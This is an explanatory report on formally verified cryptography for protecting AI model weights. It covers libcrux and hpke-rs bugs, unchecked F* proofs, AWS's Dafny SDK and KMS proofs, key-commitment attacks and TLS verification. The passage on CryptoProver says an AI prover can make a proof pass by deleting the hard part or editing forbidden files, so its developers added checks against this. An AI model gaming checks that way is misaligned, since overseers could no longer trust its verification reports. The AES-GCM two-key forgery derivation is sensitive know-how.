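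libcrux's versions for different processors handled byte order inconsistently in this interface. Signal users on several operating systems had messages that failed to decrypt until a fix arrived, according to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper. HACL*'s users had run into byte-order errors too, also in unverified support code.

The nonce bug in hpke-rs was potentially more serious. HPKE gives each message in a session its own nonce by combining a fixed starting value with a message counter i:

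nonceᵢ = base ⊕ i

The HPKE standard requires a program to stop before its message counter passes 2⁹⁶ − 1. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reported that hpke-rs stored this counter in 32 bits and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach, so the check never triggered. When a counter overflows, a Rust program compiled for debugging halts, but one compiled for release normally restarts the counter from zero. After 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion), the next message therefore reused the first one's nonce, which undermines the secrecy and authentication tags of AES-GCM. The fix replaced the ordinary addition with one that reports an overflow.

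Few programs would have reached the limit. A KMS that opens a new session for each data key sends one message per session. A program that sent a terabyte of weights through a single session would reach the limit only if it cut them into chunks of less than about 233 bytes. But a busy connection carrying a million messages per second would reach it in 72 minutes.

The other seven bugs varied a lot in severity:

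- hpke-rs didn't reject an X25519 result of all zeros, although the HPKE standard requires this. An attacker who supplied a specially chosen public key could force that result and predict the session keys.
- In libcrux's code for a protocol called PSQ, the AES-GCM primitive correctly reported a bad tag, but the wrapper around it then crashed the program. The right error handling was already in the file, commented out.
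- On Arm chips without a particular instruction, substitute code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted SHA-3 hashes, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. The engineer Filippo Valsorda reported this in November 2025, after the same seed produced different public keys on two machines.
- Key generation for Ed25519 signatures fixed five bits of the random seed before hashing it. This reduced the number of possible seeds from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, which is still far too many to search.
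- For every valid ECDSA signature on P-256, the library accepted a second valid form. This mainly affects systems such as Bitcoin, which need each signature to be unique.
- The ML-DSA verifier applied the wrong limit to the numbers in a signature.
- The same verifier checked the wrong count while unpacking a signature.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes the last two. At the middle security level, the largest number in a signature must stay below 524,092. libcrux doubled a constant in its check, which raised the limit to 1,048,380. The signature format can't hold a number above 524,288, so the check could never fail. Honest signers never produce signatures that break the rule, but a malicious signer could produce one that libcrux accepted and other libraries rejected. This would be a problem if the signature were on firmware or an attestation report.

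### Two copied constants

The four remaining errors were in the specifications and proofs, and Symbolic Software found none that made the running code return a wrong answer. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* traces two of the four to constants copied from a neighbouring function.

ML-KEM saves space by compressing each number modulo q = 3329 to d bits. To decompress a value y, the program computes qy/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers round a division by N by adding N/2 first and then rounding down, so the correct formula is

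(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

The F* specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and the compression function is directly above it in the file. The error is easy to see with small inputs:

| d | y | Correct result | Specification's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

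The two formulas disagree on every input at four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. Symbolic Software says they do so at all five, but for d = 11 the constants are 1664 and 1024, which are close enough that the results agree for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

libcrux's Rust code uses the correct formula. A genuine attempt to prove that this code meets the specification would therefore have failed, and somebody would have found the mistake. Nobody did for 18 months, because the module containing that proof was on the list of admitted modules.

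The second copied constant was in a proof. ML-KEM packs sixteen 12-bit numbers into 24 bytes, and the function that unpacks them can return anything from 0 to 4095. A lemma (a smaller theorem used in proving a larger one) stated that each result fits in one bit. The bound was apparently copied from the lemma for 1-bit numbers and never changed to 12. If all 24 bytes are 255, every result is 4095, and the lemma implies that 4095 is less than 2. A prover that accepts one false statement can prove any other, including that broken code is correct.

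Three things kept F* from noticing:

1. The build listed this module as slow, and by default it admitted slow modules instead of checking them.
2. The proof script tested whether F* was in its lax mode, which skips the solver, and if so accepted every goal.
3. No script or automated test in the repository ever turned on checking for slow modules.

The library's status page nevertheless gave the file a "yes" for correctness. The file's own header described its verification status as "Lax".

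Neither of the other two specification errors involves a copied constant, though one involves a copied variable. ML-KEM converts polynomials into NTT form to multiply them faster. The encryption specification added a polynomial in NTT form to two in ordinary form without first converting it back, which gives a meaningless result. The Rust function does the conversion, but its postcondition repeated the specification's mistake, and F* had checked the function only in lax mode.

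In ML-DSA, the specification of a multiplication used in AVX2 code (AVX2 is a set of fast instructions on x86 processors) computed x · x instead of x · y. The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and instead given it about five unproved statements describing ordinary multiplication. Existing proofs may therefore have reached true conclusions, but they relied on statements that contradict the definition. Running the proofs would not have exposed this error, because F* accepts such statements as axioms, but it would have exposed the other three.

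### How much of ML-KEM had checked proofs?

F* checked proofs for about 58.4 percent of the ML-KEM code that applications deploy, according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post about Kobeissi's findings. It checked none for the code that uses Neon, the fast instructions on 64-bit Arm chips.

Cryspen hadn't claimed a proof for the Neon code. In 2025 the ML-KEM package's description, copied in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), limited the verification claim to the portable and AVX2 code and the generic code for the high-level algorithms. Readers could tell from that description that Arm phones and servers ran unverified routines, but they couldn't tell from the announcement about Signal, even though Signal runs mostly on phones.

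### Five kinds of failure, and AWS's record

Kobeissi sorts the bugs into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's summary describes. The examples below closely fit those descriptions.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model used in the proof | The Arm substitute code that corrupted SHA-3 |
| Code that calls a verified primitive omits a check or mishandles an error | The missing check for an all-zero X25519 result |
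| A specification is consistent but leaves out a rule that real systems need | The second valid form of each ECDSA signature |
| Glue code joins verified parts incorrectly | The ML-DSA check that used the wrong count |
| The specification or proof is wrong | The ML-KEM decompression constant |

The first four bugs occurred at the verification boundary, the line between code covered by a proof and code trusted without one. Such bugs can happen no matter how good the proofs are. The fifth bug undermines the proofs themselves.

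Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptography, but judged that AWS managed them better. AWS says its proofs cover parts of its library, runs them automatically on every change to the code, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors. AWS describes the AES-GCM proof inconsistently in its READMEs, but readers can discover this because it publishes the proof's conditions.

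AWS claims less for its ML-KEM implementation than Cryspen did for its own. *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026) reports that engineers prove memory safety for the C code and functional correctness for only some of it, and use HOL Light to prove the handwritten assembly correct. Cryspen aimed to prove functional correctness for the whole algorithm, which is harder and leaves more room to claim more than has been proved.

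### Can hax check a program and still miss the bug?

Kobeissi's first paper is mostly about proofs that nobody ran. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), a second paper that appeared in April, covers what can go wrong when F* does check the translated code. It identifies three classes of gap: hax changes the program's meaning, hax's libraries leave an operation undescribed, or an annotation inserts an unproved fact. Kobeissi demonstrates these gaps with five small programs written for that purpose, not with bugs in libcrux.

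One example imitates ML-DSA signing, which generates candidate signatures in a loop and discards any that would reveal something about the private key. To reason about a loop, F* needs a number that gets smaller on every pass. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax supplies a constant 0. F* would then have to show that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible, so it can prove nothing about what the loop does. If a programmer reversed the loop's condition, so that it accepted the unsafe candidates and discarded the safe ones, the proof would not catch the mistake.

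Another demonstration uses ChaCha20, which rotates 32-bit words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. hax's library declared rotation as a function that takes two numbers and returns one, but didn't define the result, so F* couldn't distinguish a rotation by 16 bits from a rotation by 15. An ordinary test against published results would immediately catch code that rotated by the wrong amount. HACL* avoids the gap by defining rotation in terms of shifts.

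In a third case, a program sets a bit that Ed25519 requires it to clear. An `assume!` annotation then makes F* treat the bit as clear. This assumption contradicts the code, so F* accepts everything that follows. Only a dishonest or careless programmer would do this, and a reviewer can find every such annotation with a text search.

The overflow demonstration is closest to a real bug. hax's model treats an overflow as an error, as a debug build of Rust does, but release builds silently wrap around. F* can prove a function correct for sufficiently small inputs. If unverified code calls that function with larger inputs, the release build returns a wrong answer where the model would have stopped with an error.

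F* fully accepted the overflow, Ed25519 and ChaCha20 programs. The two programs with faulty loops failed because of an unrelated limitation in F*, and Symbolic Software says that projects normally respond to this by admitting the module. Kobeissi told hax's maintainers about the loop default, which takes one line to fix. Some gaps, such as the loss of information about Rust's references, would need a deeper redesign. Symbolic Software concedes that hax verifies what it claims to for plain arithmetic and loops with fixed bounds.

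### The developers' reply and the fixes

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February 2026 that formal verification can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest, but has never meant that a library has no bugs. Not all of libcrux has been verified. The proofs depend on the Rust compiler, hax and F*, and Cryspen doesn't guarantee that compiled programs are free of timing leaks. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs and took responsibility for the one in the Arm substitute code. He also wrote that Cryspen was revising its website and repositories to describe its guarantees more precisely, and was clarifying its policy on security advisories.

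The most disputed sentence in the reply was that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The order of events matters here:

- On 4 December 2025, an advisory appeared for the Arm bug, as recorded in GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025).
- On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published its first findings, all of them in unverified code.
- On 12 February, Bhargavan published the reply. Cryspen also issued an advisory for libcrux, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), which credits Kobeissi with reporting the Ed25519 and AES-GCM bugs. Symbolic Software answered the same day with the three errors in ML-KEM's specification and proofs.
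- On 13 February, an advisory for hpke-rs covered the nonce bug and the missing X25519 check. It had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to CVE Reports (2026), in *GHSA-G433-PQ76-6CMF*.
- On 17 February, Symbolic Software published the two ML-DSA verifier bugs, and two days later added the faulty multiplication.
- On 4 March, Cryspen merged fixes for both verifier bugs. Symbolic Software's update two days later lists no fix for the multiplication.
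- On 19 August, the libcrux bugs from February received a number in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as DevGuard's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) shows.

Bhargavan's statement came before anyone had published an error in the specifications or proofs, although all four errors were already in the repository. Read literally, the statement is still consistent with Kobeissi's thirteen findings, because none of them is a fault in running code whose proof F* had checked. But Cryspen's status page listed the unpacking code as verified, and the proof of that code contained a false lemma. Users who relied on that page would reasonably have counted the lemma as part of the verified code.

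Bhargavan also wrote in the reply that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any change. That statement is harder to defend because the build skipped slow modules by default.

According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan later told *The Register* that "we did not do great" on advisories. Cryspen's policy is now to publish an advisory for any libcrux release that includes bug fixes, as quoted in GitLab's copy of the February advisory. Notices have continued to appear, including RustSec's *AVX2 Implementation Did Not Fully Reduce Intermediate Values* (2026), which describes a fault in ML-DSA for which the developers know of no harmful input.

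### Was the method at fault, or the claims?

The case gives little reason to doubt proofs that somebody has run. hax would have required a proof that the counter in hpke-rs couldn't overflow, but nobody had applied it to that code. Independent tests of libcrux's ML-KEM code are also reassuring. bshastry's *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* describes about ten million runs that compared it with other implementations and found no disagreement.

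Wrong specifications remain a risk. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an example in an implementation of FrodoKEM, another post-quantum key exchange, that an AI agent had written and verified. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the algorithm. All the proofs succeeded and the code passed the tests for the smallest version. Only published test results for the larger versions revealed the error. Running a specification on such tests takes little effort, and it would have exposed libcrux's wrong decompression constant the first time a test decompressed zero.

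The claims were the weaker part. Cryspen's package descriptions were fairly careful, its public announcements were not, and its status page contradicted its build settings. An AI developer choosing a library for its loader can't resolve that kind of contradiction by reading the word "verified" on a website. Kobeissi proposes an audit that needs only a text editor and command-line tools:

1. Search the source and build scripts for code that the proofs skip or admit.
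2. Compare the specifications with the published standard, especially constants and bounds.
3. Confirm that the proofs really reach the solver.
4. Compare the public claims with the build settings.

The second step needs someone who understands the algorithm. Much of the rest can run automatically, which matters more as AI systems write more of the proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which wrote the internal specifications and proofs for the portable version of a Rust library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. People still had to supply the top-level specification and a trusted library. An AI can make a proof pass verification by deleting the difficult part, so CryptoProver's developers added eight automatic checks, including for removed proof obligations and for edits to files the AI must not change.

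## Can envelope encryption and key-management logic be verified?

Much of the logic for envelope encryption and key management can be verified. AWS has used the verification language Dafny to write code that opens encrypted files, and has published a machine-checked proof of a protocol inside its Key Management Service (KMS). These proofs do not cover the cryptographic primitives, the network code or the contents of the policy that controls who may use a key.

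The AWS Encryption SDK splits files into chunks, encrypts the chunks and stores the wrapped data keys in front of them. Another AWS library, the Cryptographic Material Providers Library, wraps and unwraps those keys, using either AWS's KMS or wrapping keys from elsewhere. AWS wrote it in Dafny and compiles it to Java, .NET, Python, Rust and Go.

The Dafny version of the SDK itself is available in fewer languages. AWS gives instructions for translating it to .NET and Rust, and the Go package on pkg.go.dev also contains frame-handling code generated from Dafny. The C, Java, Python and JavaScript SDKs are separate implementations of AWS's written specification. A loader written in Python can therefore use Dafny-generated code to unwrap its key but rely on the separate Python implementation to read the file.

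### One decryption, step by step

When a loader opens an encrypted weights file, the SDK does the following:

1. It parses the header, which contains an algorithm number, a random message ID, one or more wrapped data keys and the chunk size. The header can also include an encryption context, a set of labels (such as a model's name) that the file authenticates but doesn't hide.
2. It unwraps a data key, usually by calling the KMS.
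3. It derives a message key from the data key and the message ID, using HKDF. Files that share a data key still get different message keys, so the developer doesn't have to track how much data each data key has encrypted.
4. It checks a tag that covers the whole header.
5. It checks and decrypts the chunks, which AWS calls frames, one at a time.
6. If the file has a digital signature at the end, it checks that too.

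Dafny rejects a program that might read past the end of an array, overflow a fixed-size integer or call a function without meeting its precondition. It checks stronger properties only if a programmer has written them as postconditions. AWS provides a command that runs the verifier over all the SDK's Dafny files, but the README doesn't list the theorems, so users have to look for them in the source.

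| Stage | What Dafny always checks | What a postcondition could add | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the header | Reads stay inside the buffer | The parsed fields match the bytes exactly | Whether the format contains everything it needs |
| Unwrap the data key | The code can't use a key after a failed call | The code tries only the keys that the caller named | The KMS and the network client |
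| Derive the message key | Inputs satisfy the declared preconditions | The right inputs go to HKDF | HKDF itself |
| Check each frame | The frame counter can't overflow | Frames are in order and none is missing | AES-GCM |

AWS also uses a tool called Duvet, which links each requirement in the written specification to the code meant to satisfy it and reports any requirement without a link. The links are only annotations, so they don't show that the code is correct, and Duvet can't detect requirements missing from the specification.

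### The native code underneath

The Dafny code doesn't implement AES. Each language version calls a native library for the cryptographic primitives. The Python version of the Material Providers Library uses the `cryptography` package, and the Java version uses Bouncy Castle. The Dafny code also relies on native code for the clock, locks and KMS calls. Dafny accepts a description of what each of these native functions does without checking it.

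Several fixes in the library's changelog were to this outer layer. In October 2024, AWS corrected Python time functions that should have returned integers. A month later, it fixed a Python cache that could keep a lock after an unexpected error. The changelog also records a typo, probably in the Dafny logic itself, in the code that validates encryption materials. In the February 2026 release, AWS added fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs.

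The .NET version had a fault where ordinary code calls Dafny code. Before version 4.1.0, it did not enforce the constraints on users' input, according to release notes from AWS (2024). A missing required value always caused a null-reference error. Dafny had proved the code behind that interface correct only for callers that met its preconditions, and nothing required the .NET callers to meet them.

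Using AWS-LC for the primitives would fill only some of these gaps. The SDK passes additional data to AES-GCM with every frame, but the AWS-LC proof covers only calls without additional data. The SDK also uses HKDF with SHA-512 by default, and AWS's proof list includes SHA-512 itself but not HKDF with SHA-512.

### Two terabytes in 488 million frames

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 TB. One AES-GCM call can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, and

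2 × 10¹² / (2³⁶ − 32) ≈ 29.1,

so the file needs at least 30 calls, each with its own nonce. In the SDK's old unframed format a message was a single call, and this model would need 30 separate messages. The framed format that AWS now recommends allows up to 2³² − 1 frames per message, so one message is enough. With the default frame size, it contains

2 × 10¹² / 4,096 = 488,281,250 frames,

about 11 percent of the maximum. Each frame adds a 4-byte sequence number, a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which comes to 15.6 GB, or 0.8 percent of the file. Larger frames would reduce this overhead, but the loader has to hold a whole frame in memory before it can check the tag.

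AWS documents that the SDK builds each nonce from eight zero bytes and the 4-byte frame number, so security depends on the frame counter. If a programmer stored the counter in 16 bits, it would wrap around after 65,536 frames, or 268 MB. Over the whole model, each nonce would encrypt about 7,450 different frames, and the ciphertext would leak information about the weights. Tests on small files would miss this bug, but Dafny would catch it because it requires a proof that adding 1 to the counter gives a number that still fits in 16 bits.

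The order of the frames needs a separate check. According to AWS, each tag covers the message ID, the frame's number, its length and a label that marks it as regular or final. This stops an attacker from renumbering a frame, but not from moving it. If the host that relays the file swaps frames 7 and 8 but leaves each with its original number and nonce, both tags are still valid, and a loader that doesn't check the order would put 4,096 weights in the wrong places. The SDK has to stop when frame 8 arrives straight after frame 6. This check matters most for files without a signature, according to a comment in AWS's JavaScript code reproduced in Snyk's *How to use @aws-crypto/serialize*.

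An attacker could also cut the file short. If the host stops after frame 300,000,000, every delivered frame is authentic and in order, but more than a third of the model is missing. The SDK therefore requires a final frame, which starts with four bytes of `FF`. Its tag covers the "final" label, so an attacker can't turn a regular frame into a final one.

Programmers could easily get these details wrong. The `FF` marker goes where a regular frame has its number, so no regular frame can be numbered 2³² − 1. Because 2 TB divides exactly into 4,096-byte frames, the format lets an encryption program either mark the last full frame as final or add an empty final frame after it, and a loader has to accept both.

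A postcondition could cover all of these cases by stating that if decryption succeeds, the output is the plaintext of frames 1 to n in order, and frame n is the only final frame. It would apply only after the function finishes. A loader that sends weights to the GPU as the frames arrive can't confirm that the file is complete until it reaches the end, so until then it must be able to discard everything it has loaded.

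### A property missing from the specification

In 2020, Thai Duong of Google showed that one file made by the AWS Encryption SDK could decrypt to different plaintexts for two recipients, with every tag check succeeding. GCVE's *PYSEC-2020-261* (2020) reproduces Duong's advisory.

The attack takes advantage of something AES-GCM was never designed to prevent. Someone without the key can't produce a ciphertext that passes the tag check, but someone who knows two keys can produce one that passes under both. For a single block B₁ of authenticated data, the tag is

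B₁H² + LH + J,

where H and J depend on the key (J also depends on the nonce), L encodes the length, and addition means XOR. The attacker appends a second block, B₂, and requires the tags under the two keys to be equal:

B₁H³ + B₂H² + LH + J = B₁H′³ + B₂H′² + LH′ + J′

B₂ is the only unknown, so

B₂ = [B₁(H³ + H′³) + L(H + H′) + J + J′] / (H² + H′²)

The SDK allows several wrapped data keys in one file so that several recipients can open it. Each recipient uses the first key it can unwrap. The attacker wraps a different data key for each recipient, then uses the formula once for the header and once for the message.

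A malicious insider could use this against a developer who sends the same encrypted model to a safety team and an inference cluster. Both would receive the same bytes, with the same hash, but decrypt them to different files. Making both files working models would be harder, because at any given position, choosing the plaintext P under one key fixes the plaintext under the other as P′ = P ⊕ S ⊕ S′, where S and S′ are the two keystreams. The insider would have to put the two models in different parts of the file and rely on loaders that ignore the rest.

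The AWS Encryption SDK's message format lacked key commitment, the property that a ciphertext is valid under only one key. NVD's *CVE-2020-8897 Detail* lists the Java, Python, C and JavaScript SDKs before version 2.0.0 as vulnerable. None of these was the Dafny version, but verifying them in Dafny would not have prevented the flaw, because their code correctly implemented the format.

AWS fixed the flaw by changing the format. The SDK now derives a commitment string from the data key, also with HKDF, and stores it in the header. A recipient recomputes the string and rejects the file if it doesn't match the stored one. To repeat the attack, someone would need two data keys that give the same string, which amounts to finding a collision in a strong hash function.

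AWS's *Improved client-side encryption* announced this change and another that lets callers restrict which wrapping keys they accept. Duong had found that the KMS identified the wrapping key from information inside the wrapped data key, which could be replaced by an attacker, who could therefore substitute a whole file encrypted under their own KMS key. If the victim's permissions allowed using outside keys, the loader would open the attacker's model as though it were the developer's.

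Key commitment has caused trouble in AWS's encryption clients twice since then:

- In December 2025, AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) reported that six clients for its S3 storage service lacked the property when they kept the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file". An attacker needed permission to write to the storage bucket, as NVD's *CVE-2025-14759 Detail* explains for the .NET client. An attacker who controls storage usually has that permission.
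- In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) described a way around the commitment check in the Python Encryption SDK. If two parts of a program had different commitment policies but shared a cache of data keys, the stricter policy could fail to take effect.

AWS had known about the problem for five years when it fixed the S3 clients, which suggests that lessons from specifying one product aren't automatically applied to the next. The Python bug is different because the requirement existed, but one code path bypassed it. A verifier could have caught this if someone had also stated the property for cached keys. The bug was probably in handwritten Python, since it affected versions back to 2.0, which came out years before AWS released any Dafny-based Python code.

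### What has AWS proved about its KMS?

The public proof about AWS's KMS covers a protocol at the top of its key hierarchy. Customers' wrapping keys are encrypted under domain keys. These domain keys appear in plaintext only in the memory of hardware security modules (HSMs), which are locked-down devices that lose their secrets when they lose power. The protocol controls which HSMs and human operators belong to a group and passes the group's encrypted domain keys between HSMs.

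Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service*, proved its security in EasyCrypt, a prover for computational security proofs. Their attacker can add and remove machines, and can insert, delete or change messages. They showed that the protocol still behaves like an ideal encryption service, although the attacker may be able to stop it responding. The attacker's chance of doing better is below

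2 × ((q_ops + q_hsm) × ε_sig + q_dom × ε_aead + ε_cr + ε_pke + ε_coll)

Here q_ops, q_hsm and q_dom are the maximum numbers of operators, HSMs and domain keys. The first four ε terms are the chances of breaking the signatures, the authenticated encryption, the hash function and the public-key encryption. The last is the chance that two signature keys coincide. All are negligible if the primitives are sound.

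The proof also assumes that any group of operators large enough to approve a change includes at least one honest person. If changes need two operators, two dishonest ones can break the system. For a developer worried about states recruiting its insiders, the number of operators required matters more than any of the ε terms.

The protocol's specification is about 500 lines long, but the running service implemented it in some 16,500 lines of Java, not counting cryptographic libraries. Nobody proved that the Java follows the protocol. AWS relied on integration tests and an automatic check, run after every code change, that no function returns a domain key without first encrypting it. The check is sensible, but a program could pass it and still write the key to a log.

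Outsiders can't easily check what the proof leaves out. Duong had to reverse-engineer the format of KMS ciphertexts in 2020 because AWS had not documented it. The HSMs had FIPS 140-2 certificates, but the proof assumes that a genuine HSM follows the protocol and doesn't cover its firmware. According to AWS, KMS encrypts data keys with AES-GCM under a new key derived for each call, so the AWS-LC proof of AES key wrap doesn't apply to this step either.

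### A verified engine and an edited policy

Permission to use a KMS key depends on AWS's general access-control system. Its authorization engine takes a request and a set of policies and returns allow or deny, more than a billion times per second for over 200 services. In 2024, AWS replaced the old Java engine with one written in Dafny and compiled to Java. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, give its central rule, where `ps` is the list of policies and `r` is the request:

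```
if MatchesDeny(ps, r) then ExplicitDeny
else if MatchesAllow(ps, r) then Allow
else ImplicitDeny
```

The team proved that the fast implementation gives the same answer as the specification for every input. They also proved 52 statements about the specification itself, including that a matching deny always overrides an allow. The new engine was three times as fast as the old one. Its 2,751 lines of Dafny code needed 11,570 lines of specification and proof. The guarantees assume that another 1,557 lines correctly describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and that a purpose-built compiler from Dafny to Java is correct. The team tested the compiler against Dafny's standard compilers but did not prove it correct.

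The specification took a lot of testing to get right. Early tests found 13 differences from the old engine. AWS then ran the two engines side by side on live requests and found seven more, all because the specification was wrong or incomplete. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. AWS could test this way because it wanted the new engine to behave exactly like the old one, but the developer of a new KMS would have no existing engine to compare against.

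AWS also develops Cedar, an open-source policy language for applications. Its developers have used the Lean prover to prove properties of a model of the language, and they use random testing to compare the model with the production Rust code. KMS key policies use AWS's older policy language, so Cedar's proofs don't cover them.

Correct enforcement doesn't help if the policy is wrong. Suppose a key's policy allows decryption only by an attested loader. An attacker takes over an administrator's account, as in the example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and adds a statement that allows decryption by the attacker. When the attacker asks to decrypt the data key, the request matches the new statement and no deny statement, so the specification requires the engine to answer `Allow`.

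An explicit deny for everyone except the loader would override the new statement, but an administrator who can add statements can usually remove the deny too. The developer needs to control changes to the policy, for example by requiring several people to approve each one. AWS operators follow a similar rule when they change a domain, but in the example one stolen customer account is enough to change the policy.

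### Where should the KMS run?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

| Location | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS, in the developer's account | Convenient, and may support attestation directly | A compromised provider or administrator can decrypt the weights |
| A custom KMS on the developer's own machine | No cloud policy for an attacker to edit | The developer must build the KMS, check attestation correctly and secure an outside network connection |
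| A custom KMS inside the TEE that runs the model | The wrapping key never leaves protected memory | The developer must still build the KMS, and storing its key is difficult |

A developer who uses the provider's KMS benefits from AWS's proofs but can't inspect how they relate to the running service. With a custom KMS, the developer can read and verify all the code but has to write it first. The Material Providers Library could reduce that work, since it accepts wrapping keys that don't come from AWS. An administrator would still install software on the developer's own machine, and could replace the KMS with a version that leaks the key.

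Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's requirements for models at Security Level 4 or 5 effectively call for a KMS inside the TEE. Some TEEs have no persistent storage, which complicates this. The KMS could keep its wrapping key in encrypted memory and never shut down, but a power failure would then destroy the key. AWS's HSMs have the same problem, and the protocol that Almeida and colleagues verified solves it by passing encrypted copies of the keys between machines. A developer could adopt that design but would need a separate proof for the code.

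Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption in all three cases. For the riskiest models, they also suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker who had edited the policy would then have to wait for the next scheduled load, which gives the developer time to notice the change.

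## How much of the encrypted network connection is verified?

A machine that loads model weights opens a TLS connection to the KMS, and often another to the storage service that holds the encrypted file. Proofs cover much of the arithmetic in these connections and some of the message handling, but no major deployed TLS library has a proof of the whole protocol.

A TLS 1.3 connection has four main parts:

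- Key exchange: the client and server send each other public values and compute a shared secret, from which they derive session keys.
- Certificate check: the server sends a certificate that links its name to a public key, and signs the conversation so far with the matching private key. The client checks both.
- Handshake state machine: the program on each side decides which message may come next and when to start encrypting.
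- Record encryption: the sender cuts the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one, usually with AES-GCM.

| Part | Deployed code with proofs | Research code with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Curve arithmetic in AWS-LC, BoringSSL and Firefox; parts of mlkem-native, a post-quantum library | Bertie, a TLS 1.3 library in Rust |
| Certificate check | Some of the signature arithmetic | Separate programs that only validate certificates |
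| Handshake state machine | Order of messages in s2n-tls, for TLS 1.2 | Bertie |
| Record encryption | AES-GCM in AWS-LC, for some inputs | miTLS and a QUIC library, both from Project Everest |

AWS-LC's AES-GCM proof covers only whole 16-byte blocks without additional data, so it doesn't cover how TLS uses the code. TLS 1.3 authenticates each record's five-byte header as additional data. It also adds a byte to the contents before encrypting them, so a full record comes to 16,385 bytes, which isn't a whole number of blocks.

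Large downloads also depend on code that changes keys. The TLS 1.3 standard advises against encrypting more than about 24 million full records under one AES-GCM key, or roughly 390 GB. A 2 TB model takes 122 million records, so a sender using one connection has to change keys at least five times.

### Proofs about models and proofs about programs

*It Takes a Village* (2025) counts TLS among the success stories of formal protocol analysis, but much of that analysis concerns models, not the software that makes the connection. A model is a short description of the messages and the attacker's abilities. Models are good at exposing design flaws. According to Ahman and colleagues, Project Everest's members found several in drafts of TLS 1.3, and the standard's editors fixed them before publication.

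A model can differ from the real protocol, however. *LURK-T* (2025), a design for keeping a TLS server's signing key in a separate service, started from an existing model of draft 18 of TLS 1.3, written for the automatic prover ProVerif. That model did not encrypt the server's certificate, its signature or the final handshake messages, so its proof covered a handshake that no standard TLS 1.3 program performs. *LURK-T* added the encryption and confirmed that the original properties still held.

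Even a perfect model of a protocol can't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. *OwlC* (Singh, Gancher and Parno, 2025) describes the connection between deployed protocol code and proofs about the protocol's design as "tenuous" and informal.

### Amazon's proofs for s2n-tls

Amazon released s2n-tls in June 2015 as a TLS library designed to be small and simple. Engineers have since proved properties of its C code, starting with HMAC and the random bit generator.

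HMAC turns a key k and a message m into a tag:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and opad and ipad are constants. TLS 1.3 uses HMAC to derive session keys and to confirm that both sides saw the same handshake. According to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, the proof reduced reasoning about 103 lines of C to reasoning about three lines of Cryptol. It has three stages:

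1. In Rocq, the engineers proved that an attacker without the key can't tell the output of the short specification from random bits, given standard assumptions about the hash function.
2. Real programs receive messages in pieces, so the engineers proved that processing the pieces in turn gives the same tag as processing the whole message.
3. They used SAW to show that the C code matches the piece-by-piece specification.

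The second stage relies on a lemma that processing m₁ and then m₂ has the same effect as processing their concatenation, m₁ ‖ m₂. SAW couldn't prove this for every length, so the engineers checked it for selected key and message sizes that exercised every branch. They also assumed that the hash functions were correct, which AWS-LC's proof would support for SHA-384.

The random bit generator supplies the private values for the key exchange, so an attacker who could predict its output could compute the session keys. The engineers proved that the generator's C code matches a specification, but they didn't connect that specification to a security proof, as they had for HMAC.

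Verifying the handshake took eight months, compared with about three each for HMAC and the generator. The engineers wrote a Cryptol specification by hand from the TLS standards, then used SAW to help show that the specification allows every sequence of messages s2n-tls can produce. This rules out errors such as switching on encryption before the two sides have agreed on keys. The work also exposed a bug, a set of missing branches in the state machine.

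The engineers' 2018 handshake proof was for TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 has a different sequence of messages, so it needs its own specification. The proof also did not cover the contents of the messages, so a server could send every message in order and still put the wrong key in one of them. It relied on the assumption that the protocol in the standards was secure.

The proofs run automatically whenever somebody changes the code. In the first 956 runs, the engineers had to update the proofs by hand only three times. They also insert known bugs and confirm that the proofs fail, which guards against a broken tool that accepts everything.

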